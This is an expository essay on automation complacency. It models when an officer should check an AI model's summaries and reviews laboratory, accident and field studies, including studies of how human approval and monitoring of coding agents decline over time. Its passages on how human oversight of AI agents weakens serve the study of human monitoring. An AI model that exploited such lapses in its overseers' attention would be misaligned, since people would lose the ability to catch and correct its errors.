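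She does not know the true error rate, so she estimates it and updates the estimate with experience. Suppose her course taught her that the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and she believes this as firmly as if she had seen forty outputs herself, two of them wrong. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(2, 38). Each correct output adds one to the total without adding an error, so after *n* correct outputs in a row her estimate is 2 / (40 + *n*). It falls to 2.5 per cent after forty correct outputs, which takes eight working days at five summaries a day.

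Her reasoning so far is sound, but she may have been lucky. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a run of forty correct outputs has about a 13 per cent chance of happening (0.95 to the power of 40). Out of a hundred officers who learned the right figure and updated it properly, about thirteen would decide to stop checking before the end of the second week, even though they should have continued.

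The result depends heavily on how firmly the officer holds the 5 per cent error rate she learned. If she gave it the weight of four hundred observed cases instead of forty, she would need four hundred correct outputs to reach the threshold. A model that was really wrong 5 per cent of the time would almost never produce that many in a row.

It depends even more on the stakes. The figures below use the same ten-minute check, 80 per cent chance of catching an error and original belief worth forty cases.

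| Loss from an uncaught error | Error rate above which checking pays | Correct outputs in a row before her estimate falls that low | Time at five a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 minutes | 2.5% | 40 | 8 working days |
| 1,000 minutes | 1.25% | 120 | 24 working days |
| 5,000 minutes | 0.25% | 760 | 152 working days |
| 50,000 minutes | 0.025% | 7,960 | 1,592 working days |

The last row, more than six years of work, applies to the bridge if sending a column of tanks onto a bridge that cannot carry them would lose the brigade something like 50,000 minutes. After three hundred correct summaries the officer's estimate would be about 0.6 per cent, more than twenty times the threshold, and a ten-minute check of the engineers' report would have saved an expected 235 minutes. On the rational view, then, she was right to stop opening the sources for routine summaries but wrong to treat the bridge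 as routine. She could have told the two apart from the summary alone, since it mentioned heavy vehicles.

The result also depends on whose loss *L* measures. If the officer counts only her own loss from an error, perhaps an awkward conversation that she considers as bad as losing fifty minutes, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 25 per cent. Her checking could then be optimal, or eutactic, given her own losses but badly complacent given the brigade's. The calculation doesn't determine whose losses to count, so an organisation that calls her irrational has to show that she was responsible for weighing its losses.

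### What a clean record leaves out

A run of correct outputs is weaker evidence than it seems. If two hundred outputs in a row are correct, the officer can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is no higher than about 1.5 per cent. That is good enough for summaries with a 500-minute loss, but far from adequate for bridges. To rule out a rate above 0.025 per cent with the same confidence, she would need about twelve thousand correct outputs in a row.

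Even these figures assume she knows the outputs were correct, but she knows only that they passed her checks. If her checks catch four errors in five, forty summaries from a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time have about a 20 per cent chance of all passing, not 13. Two hundred passes would rule out only error rates above about 1.9 per cent.

A much bigger flaw appears when the checks stop. Suppose a colleague's model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and he has had one of those lucky runs of forty. He then stops checking and forwards another 260 summaries, about thirteen of them wrong. Unless one causes visible trouble, he counts them all as correct, and his estimate drops from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent. It would have dropped to the same figure if the model had been wrong once in a thousand times, or once in five, because it now falls with every summary he forwards, whether or not the summary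 is correct.

His estimate of the error rate should have stayed at 2.5 per cent, where it stood when he last had any evidence. The difference matters for a more important summary, where an error would lose him 1,000 minutes and checking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1.25 per cent. He should open the source if the rate is 2.5 per cent, but the lower rate he now assumes would lead him to skip it. He is also losing time on the ordinary summaries. Skipping the checks has saved him 2,600 minutes, but they would have caught about ten of the errors and saved 5,200 minutes.

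The argument that checking less is rational is weakest when applied to people who keep reducing their checks. The first reduction can be a fair response to evidence, but later ones often rest on evidence that the person has stopped collecting. Moray and Inagaki's ideal operator already knows how reliable the source is, whereas a real operator can find out only by checking.

The rule *e* × *d* × *L* > *c* treats each summary in isolation, but a check also gives information about the model that improves every later decision. A fully rational officer would count the value of that information and go on checking a few summaries even when the rule doesn't justify it. If the colleague had picked one in ten at random, he would have made twenty-six more checks and had about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one error. Catching one would have raised his estimate back above the threshold. The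 extra checks would have taken 260 minutes, a tenth of the time he saved by not checking.

People outside offices make the same sort of inference from much less evidence. On 14 May 2015 a team of track workers near Doncaster in England had a near miss with a train. Aerossurance reports that they had walked back from their site safely earlier that day while trains were running, and so assumed that they could do it again after lunch. At 95 per cent confidence, one safe walk rules out only a risk above 95 per cent. The workers all agreed that complacency had played a part.

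Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarises, would replace the word "complacency" in such cases with two plainer explanations. Either people did not perceive the risk, or they perceived it and were willing to tolerate it. In the officer's calculation, the first means that the estimate of *e* is too low, and the second means that *L* is small or *c* is large. The two call for different remedies. Showing the colleague his thirteen errors would correct his estimate, but it would have little effect on someone who already knew about them and thought the time was better spent elsewhere.

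### A simulator with a known minimum

Moray and Inagaki had asked for a comparison of what people sample with what they should sample. Researchers in Berlin made this comparison using AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch used the simulation to test fifty-six engineering students, following a method that Bahner and colleagues had introduced in 2008.

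The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When something breaks, an alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred and send the right repair order, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random. A repair takes a minute, during which the operator has to control the damaged part by hand. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays on and the operator has to continue the manual work.

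Forty-two of the students had an aid that named the fault. They could accept its diagnosis or verify it by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. This made checking measurable in a way it had not been with the four gauges of the flight simulation. Every fault had known symptoms, so Manzey and colleagues could list in advance the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults needed two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two interventions in the system. The computer logged every click, and the researchers compared the log with the list.

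All the students had trained for hours and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave eighteen correct diagnoses over two hours, but its nineteenth was wrong.

Up to that point, the students' behaviour largely fitted the view that checking less is rational. They opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening a steady average of 93.5 per cent of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues describe this as optimisation, because the students had reduced the effort of a check without making it any less conclusive. Anyone who had only counted clicks would have seen a decline and might have reported complacency.

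The students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They completed almost 98 per cent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the hardest. The shortfall on hard faults was greatest among students whose aid would also carry out the repair once they approved it. They usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions, which took the most time.

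When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, eighteen of the forty-two students (43 per cent) accepted it. Thirteen of the fourteen who had worked without an aid throughout identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose, and most of the eighteen would probably have got it right alone.

Seven of the eighteen had not opened all the necessary readings. They fit Moray's description of a complacent operator quite well, since they fell short of a standard the researchers had set beforehand. It would be hard to argue that they were sensibly saving effort, because eighteen correct diagnoses rule out only error rates above about 15 per cent, a check took a few clicks, and they had been told to make it.

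The other eleven had opened every reading they needed to detect the aid's error, but still sent the wrong repair order.

### Looking without seeing

The timing of their clicks shows that, while the aid was right, students who later accepted its wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as those who later rejected it. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others kept to their usual pace. This suggests that the students who missed the error had not noticed the conflict, because someone who saw it and sided with the aid would probably have hesitated first.

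Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with eighty-eight students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had checked too little. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it.

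Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A questionnaire cannot fully distinguish a reading that someone never took in from one they took in and then misremembered to fit the diagnosis. Seventy-three of the seventy-seven people who caught the error could recall what they had checked, so the questions were not too hard, although these people had an advantage because a surprising number is easier to remember than an ordinary one. The answers and the timing in the first experiment together make inattention the most likely explanation for most of the complete checks that failed. The split between incomplete and complete checks is much less certain. There were seven incomplete checks and eleven complete ones in one experiment, and six and five in the other. In the earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, most of the people who followed wrong advice had not checked fully.

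The results confirm one part of Moray and Inagaki's argument, that a miss does not show that someone sampled too little. More than half the students who missed the first wrong diagnosis in the first experiment had sampled everything they needed. The results also address the complaint that researchers had no standard to measure complacency against, since some people still fell below the standard once one was in place.

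They do not settle whether checking less can be rational, because the list of necessary readings is not the normative checking rate. It specifies what a person must open to verify a diagnosis, on the assumption that every diagnosis should be verified. Similarly, the officer can know that only the engineers' report will confirm a bridge summary without knowing whether confirming it is worth ten minutes today. To judge that, the researchers would have needed to estimate the value of the students' time and the harm done by a wrong repair.

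The second experiment also tested the rational view on a small scale, because some students saw five correct diagnoses before the wrong one and others saw twenty. If people relax as evidence for the aid builds up, the longer run should have led to more errors. Among students whose aid had not failed before, six of twenty-two accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three of twenty-two after twenty. These numbers are too small to show that a longer run helps. They are also weak evidence against the rational view, since by the officer's arithmetic fifteen more correct outputs would lower her estimate only from 4.4 to 3.3 per cent.

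The eleven complete but unsuccessful checks are harder to explain as rational. An operator who skips a check saves time, but the students who looked and didn't notice the error spent that time and gained nothing. That would be rational only if their aim was just to comply with the instruction to check.

Their results also bear on *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, which the officer's calculation put at 80 per cent. In the first experiment, thirty-five students opened every necessary reading, and at most twenty-four of them (69 per cent) caught the wrong diagnosis. If the officer's checks became so careless that they caught only 40 per cent of errors, the error rate above which checking routine summaries is worthwhile would double, from 2.5 to 5 per cent. She could then correctly conclude that her checks were no longer worth ten minutes each and stop making them, when it would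 be better to read the source reports properly.

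## The view that complacency is a label for problems of work and organisation

If an investigator blames the bridge error on the officer's complacency, the brigade can reprimand her, remind everyone of the rule and repeat the course. But suppose her duty roster leaves her twenty minutes to check five summaries, which takes fifty. Her section chief asks every morning whether the summaries went out by nine, but has never asked whether anyone opened a source. She also has to log in to a second system to open one. Another officer working under the same conditions would probably stop checking too, however well the brigade had trained him.

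Critics of the term "complacency" think the word describes a missed failure without explaining it. In their view, it directs attention to the person who missed the failure, when in many cases the causes are workload, equipment and management.

### A folk model

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, a common-sense explanation that researchers treat as if it were scientific. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that can be measured. Saying that she missed the weight limit because she was complacent adds little to saying that she missed it. It would be more useful to know how many sources she opened, how long she spent on each, and what else she had to finish that morning.

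They also argued that no evidence could count against a folk model. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, illustrates the problem with an exchange from John Flach, another critic of such terms. One speaker asks why a person lost situation awareness, and the other answers that the person was complacent. The first asks how anyone knows that, and the other replies that the person lost situation awareness. The old definition of complacency as self-satisfaction had the same flaw.

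Their remaining criticism was that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. In 2006 an airline crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. Dekker objects that investigators blamed the accident on both complacency and a loss of awareness. The pilots had steered to that runway themselves, so experiments on people who overlook the failures of an automated engine monitor have little bearing on the crew's mistake.

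Dekker's main concern in 2015 was what happens to people given these labels. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore negligently caused two deaths. After an accident, anyone can list facts that the operator did not know, and a court can treat the list as proof of a broken duty. This is a serious objection to how people use the terms, but it does not show that the terms are empty, because prosecutors could misuse a sound measurement of fatigue in the same way.

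Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, criticised the practice of dividing work by listing what people do better and what machines do better, as if handing a task to a machine left the rest of the job unchanged. They argued that automation transforms the work, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. This helps to explain the officer's position. To write the summaries herself, she had to read the engineers' reports. Once the model took over the writing, reading the reports became a separate task, and nobody had set aside time for it.

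### What the 2008 reply answers

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are concepts with a large body of experiments behind them. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. This distinction avoids circular explanations. If a controller's heart rate and ratings of effort both rise while she makes no mistakes, her workload has risen without a change in her performance, so a theory that predicted constant workload would be wrong.

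The reply is convincing about the three concepts it set out to defend, but complacency, Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, is not one of them. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) calls their critique "thoroughly debunked" in a passage about situation awareness. The same verdict on complacency would have to be based on the complacency experiments.

Those experiments answer the criticism that no evidence could disprove the idea of complacency. The 1993 results could have contradicted the prediction that people monitor an aid less well when its reliability is constant than when it varies. Thackray and Touchstone expected people to miss conflicts, but their results did not support this. In the life-support simulation, Manzey and his colleagues could identify an incomplete check before the aid had made any error, regardless of whether the student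 later missed the error. Accident investigators rarely have a list of the necessary readings or a log of what people opened, so the criticism that the reasoning is circular still applies to most uses of "complacency" after an accident.

The complaint about labels also has some merit. "Complacency" fits the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis after an incomplete check, but not those who accepted it after opening every reading. Requiring everyone to open every reading would help only the first group. Manzey and his colleagues discovered this difference by recording what people did, which is similar to what Dekker and Hollnagel had urged researchers to do, namely study characteristics of performance instead of inferred states of mind.

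Dekker overstates his case when he writes that Moray and Inagaki had shown complacency to be "nonsense". They objected that a standard was missing, and later researchers supplied at least a partial one.

The critics' explanation can also become circular. Almost every workplace has some time pressure and some awkward software, so an investigator can always find an organisational cause for a missed error. To be testable, the view has to predict that people will catch more failures if their work changes while the aid and its record stay the same.

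Some experiments support that prediction. In a 1993 experiment, people caught nearly every failure of the engine monitor when they had no other task. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience who used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third one. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights, which greatly reduced the harm done by this first failure. The display made the problem easier to see but gave those participants no reason to trust the aid less than the others did.

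But workload and equipment cannot explain everything. The constant and variable groups in the 1993 experiment had the same tasks, screen and instructions, and differed only in the pattern of the aid's failures. Workload seems to have been necessary for the poor monitoring, but the pattern of failures determined which group monitored poorly.

### From the laboratory to the control room

A related dispute is about whether the problems that automation causes in laboratory studies also appear among professionals doing complex work. It centres on the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The higher an aid's degree of automation, meaning how much of a task it takes over, the more it should help while it works and the more it should hurt when it fails. An aid that points out nearby aircraft has a low degree of automation, and one that decides to climb and carries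 out the climb has a high one.

Wickens describes an experiment with the usual design. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm either by hand, guided by a line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six runs, but on the seventh, wrong coordinates led the arm towards a table. More automation improved speed and accuracy on the first six runs but made the failure on the seventh worse.

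Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled eighteen studies in 2014 to see whether this pattern was general. Each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task, along with either performance after an unexpected failure or people's awareness of the situation beforehand. Across the studies, more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but with worse performance after failures and poorer awareness. Wickens calls the loss of awareness weak though statistically significant, and cautions that its correlation with poor responses to failure does not show that it caused them. Few of the studies tested real operators in realistic settings.

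Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Eight crews of professional operators tested a pressure relief system, once by hand and three times with increasing help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario a valve failed to close. The degree of automation did not significantly affect how well the crews dealt with the valve, and on the researchers' measure the crews' awareness improved with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. They had already expressed doubts in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a presentation subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment".

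Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It tested awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important, not what those readings were, and an experienced operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased, as the model predicts.

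In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point but still suspected that any effect outside the laboratory was too small to matter. The debate then turned to what should count as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) criticises definitions that are too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow ones. One was the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines flight near Amsterdam. A faulty altimeter gave the automatic throttle a false height, and the throttle cut the power while the aircraft was still in the air, as it was designed to do just before touchdown.

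That is a fair point about definitions, since a pilot has to cope with the loss of power whichever component caused it. But the control-room study still did not test complacency. The procedure system gave the crews no wrong advice, so the study could not show whether they would have accepted any. It does give a reason to doubt that more automation always makes professionals worse at handling trouble.

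Wickens and his colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work settings. They add that aviation accident investigators often point to the variables in their model. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the investigators wrote their reports after the accidents and often used the terms that Dekker criticises.

### How a whole unit stops checking

Checking can also decline across an organisation while each person in it behaves sensibly. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker regards this kind of "drift into failure" as a large part of the remaining risk in otherwise very safe aviation systems.

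On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. An airborne radar crew was controlling the area and had spoken to the Black Hawks earlier, but did not warn the fighters. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational scholar, traced the accident to what he called practical drift, in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

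The operation had detailed rules, and over almost three years each unit had adjusted them to fit its own work. The helicopters regularly entered the zone before the fighters had swept it. Inside the zone, their crews kept using the radio frequency meant for the flight there and an identification code valid only outside it. Radar controllers had come to track helicopters less closely than fighters. These habits did no harm while the units had little to do with each other. On the day of the shootdown, each group relied on the others to follow the written rules.

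Snook's mechanism therefore operates between units. The officer may assume that the planner looks up load limits before routing tanks, as the planning rules require, while the planner may assume that she has opened the engineers' report, as her course requires. If each checked independently and caught four errors in five, only one error in twenty-five would get past both, but if each leaves the check to the other, every error gets through. Neither can see the danger, because each knows only that their own check is missing.

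The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process, which she called the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damage to one of these rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. They studied it, judged that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved further flights. Each safe return made similar damage seem normal and somewhat worse damage easier to accept.

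The engineers and managers did this openly, in formal reviews, and mostly followed NASA's procedures. In Snook's case practice moved away from a written rule that stayed the same, whereas in Vaughan's the organisation changed its standard for what was acceptable. The brigade would repeat the pattern Vaughan described if the officer's section wrote in its handover notes that staff should open a source "when something looks odd", then trained newcomers to do that. Nobody in the section would be complacent by the new standard, even though the same errors would get through.

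In both accounts, a long period without visible harm drives the change, as it does in the view that reliability breeds complacency. They add that colleagues and procedures can preserve the changed practice after the people who started it have left. A new officer can learn on her first morning, before she has seen a single correct summary, that nobody opens the sources. One weakness in the evidence is that Snook and Vaughan each started with a disaster and worked backwards, so neither could count the organisations that had drifted as far without an accident.

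### The Patriot crews of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, classifies them automatically, and can fire at them with little or no human action. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile.

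The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes how the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms or on conditions specific to Iraq. The first crew had about a minute to decide. Their battery lacked its normal links to headquarters because the communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

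Very few of the objects in the sky were enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the campaign involved nine ballistic missile attacks and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system mistook only one flight in ten thousand for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real attacks, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew could rightly believe that the system almost never misidentified an aircraft and still trust its warnings far too much.

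John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot during its early development. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked him to examine the crews' part in them. The general worried that the crews weren't vigilant and put unwarranted trust in automation, which is close to calling them complacent. Hawley agreed that crews trusted the system too much. But in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) and *Patriot Wars* (2017), he put most of the blame on the people who had designed the system, prepared the crews and managed the force.

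He criticised what he called undisciplined automation, in which developers had automated one function after another without working out what job this left for the operators or whether people could do it. The operators had to supervise a fast and complicated system and step in on the rare occasions when it was wrong. Army training consisted largely of rote drills, which did not prepare them to recognise those occasions, and the personnel system moved soldiers on before they could gain much expertise. Tests before the war had revealed problems with the way Patriot classified targets, but the Army neither fixed them adequately nor trained crews to deal with them. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly prepared crew is in practice operating on its own.

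The Army's handling of those test results resembles Vaughan's account, since the organisation came to tolerate a known fault. It also fits a definition in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), under which organisations as well as individuals can favour a system's output despite contrary information. The Army had that information, but a lieutenant at the console might never have seen it.

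The case supports the organisational view more strongly than the view that reliability breeds complacency. The crews expected the system to be right, which probably made them less likely to question it, as the reliability view would predict. But the Tornado was shot down only days into the war, so the Patriot crew could not have built up its trust over months of correct combat warnings. Instructors had taught crews to trust the system, and Patriot had enjoyed a reputation for success since the 1991 Gulf War. It is also unclear whether the crew checked less than a sensible crew would have in the same position. They believed that a missile was heading for their radar, had a minute to act, and might have died if they had waited for more information.

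More training of the same kind would have made the Patriot crews faster without making them more doubtful. The officer, by contrast, was taught to check and did so for several weeks. A crowded roster could explain why she stopped, but only if her work had become heavier since the first week or she had started out giving checks more time than she could sustain. If her workload and her tools were the same in the third month as in the first, the difference was her experience with the model.

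## Does checking keep falling over weeks and months?

In the invented case, the officer opened every source in her first week, few by the sixth and almost none after three months. Real people might not follow that course. Most experiments on complacency lasted an hour or two, and a decline over two hours could be followed by very different behaviour in the third month.

Her checking could change in three ways. It could decline steadily, with each month of correct summaries leading her to check less, until she opens almost no sources. It could fall quickly from every source to perhaps one in five, then stay at that level for as long as she has the job. Or it could become selective, so that she stops opening sources about the weather but still opens every source about a bridge.

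Counting opened sources can't distinguish a plateau in checking from selective checking. Suppose ten summaries in a hundred concern something as serious as a bridge, and two officers each check nineteen of the hundred. One checks all ten serious summaries and nine others. The other chooses summaries regardless of subject, so he checks about two of the serious ones. If a check catches four errors in five, she will catch 80 per cent of the errors in the serious summaries and he will catch about 15 per cent.

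### Two hours with a working aid

In Bailey and Scerbo's 2007 experiment, which linked higher trust to poorer monitoring, people's monitoring declined over three sessions. Three sessions are too few to show whether it would have kept declining or levelled off. The 1992 flight simulation looks more like a plateau, because detection among people with a constant aid stayed low for most of the two hours.

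Manzey and colleagues tracked students' checking in their second life-support experiment. Forty-four of the students worked with the diagnostic aid for four half-hour blocks, during which it gave twenty correct diagnoses. For half of them, it also gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The researchers expected a wrong diagnosis to affect trust and checking more strongly than correct ones.

Trust changed roughly as expected. It rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no failure. The one early failure cut it sharply, and trust took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover.

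Neither group's checking changed significantly from block to block over the two hours, even while trust was recovering in the group that had seen a failure. Students in that group opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings on average, and those who had seen no failure opened 92.0 per cent. But twenty diagnoses are fewer than the twenty-five summaries the officer handles in a week, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually take months or years to develop outside a laboratory.

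The early failure also seemed to make students better at catching the aid's next mistake, though this benefit may have been short-lived. Among students who saw only five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, none of the twenty-two who had seen an early failure accepted it, compared with six of the twenty-two who had not. After twenty correct diagnoses, two students who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong one, compared with three who had not. These numbers are too small to prove that the benefit faded, but the students were opening nearly all the readings, so any fading would not have shown up in a log of their clicks.

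The benefit of a failure faded faster in an experiment with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, failed the automatic tests in others, and in the rest contained a silent defect, an error that the tests did not detect. Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

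The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the eleven tasks came from only six people. If the result holds, the officer's renewed care after the bridge might last days rather than months.

The same experiment suggests that experience doesn't always weaken checking. Participants fixed ten of thirty-six silent defects in the first half of the session and eighteen of thirty-five in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but participants also learned about errors they had missed, which the officer never did in her three months.

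### One long sitting with a language model

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), thirteen volunteers at an industrial research laboratory revised plans that a language model had drafted. Each plan set out steps for answering a question, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average, and could contain errors. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Early on, participants often recalculated figures and checked intermediate results. In the second half, they hurried to finish and more often accepted answers that looked plausible.

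He and colleagues report that trust rose while checking fell, which they call a "trust-fatigue paradox". The rise in trust is doubtful because the two ratings measured different things. Before the session, participants rated their trust in information from language models at 3.62 out of 7 on average. The later rating of 5.54 was for trust in the tool's automatic merging and splitting of steps. The researchers observed the decline in checking directly but did not report how many checks people made, so its size is unknown.

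The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Participants skipped checks when they thought a change carried little risk, as selective checkers would. But they also skipped checks when they were tired or short of time, and neither makes an answer more likely to be right.

Anthropic ran a much larger test with a seeded error, using its coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask the user to approve each command before running it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent blocked it. About 17 per cent blocked it when it came early in the session, and about 5 per cent did so when it came after fifty or more other requests.

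The company was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through fifty requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Even so, the large sample and the known error make this stronger evidence of a decline than the observations of thirteen volunteers. About five in six dangerous commands got through even early on, so time was only part of the problem.

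A single session can't show whether the decline would last until the next day. If testers began the next morning by blocking 17 per cent again, the decline would come from tiredness or boredom within a session, and a graph covering several months would show a dip every day but no long-term fall. If they began at 5 per cent, the habit would have carried over, as it did for the officer, who missed the bridge in the first summary of the morning.

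### A month behind the wheel

Road trials have followed the same people for longer. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, studied twenty volunteers who drove either a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Some had only adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. Others also had Volvo's Pilot Assist, which helps keep the car in its lane. With either system, the driver still has to watch the road. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they took their hands off the wheel or handled a phone or other electronics.

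At first, drivers disengaged from driving about as often with automation as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to disengage with Pilot Assist as at the start, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The change was smaller with adaptive cruise control alone.

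Experience with the automation better explains the volunteers' disengagement than familiarity with the car and with being part of a study, which should have made them careless when driving by hand as well. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) note in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that, in the second part of the trial, the volunteers were more likely to disengage with Pilot Assist than in manual driving.

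*Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) is good evidence that attention can decline over weeks, but it does not show what curve the decline follows. The study divided four weeks of driving by ten drivers with adaptive cruise control into two equal periods. Comparing two periods can show that behaviour changed, but not whether the change was levelling off. A driver who relaxed suddenly in the third week and then stayed the same could produce the same two averages as one who got a little worse every day.

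The 2022 analysis also covered only motorway driving above 25 miles an hour, so it could not show whether drivers who relaxed on the motorway stayed attentive on more difficult roads.

Hand position and phone use are also imperfect measures of monitoring. A driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else, or take both hands off it and still watch the road. The researchers recorded what drivers did instead of asking them afterwards, which is a strength. But they did not plant any failures, so the results can't show how many the drivers would have missed. Most cars with partial automation also have safeguards against driver disengagement. If a longer trial found that disengagement levelled off, the safeguards might be the reason.

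### Hundreds of sessions with a coding agent

Coding agents can provide longer records because the software logs what users approve. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, with interruptions rising from about 5 to about 9 per cent of work steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports all these figures.

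The two trends can both be part of a shift from approving each command, which gives the user a chance to check it before it runs, to monitoring the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong. The officer makes a similar change when she stops opening sources and reads the summaries for anything odd. Monitoring takes less time, but it could not catch the error about the bridge because that summary looked normal.

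People may interrupt an agent more often without paying more attention to it. Someone who is asked to approve each command can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they turn these requests off, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent mid-task. People also interrupt for reasons other than errors, such as changing their minds about what they want.

Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as gradual and takes this as a sign of steadily accumulating trust. It also says some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product, since Claude Code asked for approval by default when the company published the analysis.

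The far end of the curve also includes only very heavy users. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the analysis on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. They may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. People who tried the product and gave it up contribute only to the early part of the curve. Some of the apparent change with experience could therefore come from a change in which users remain.

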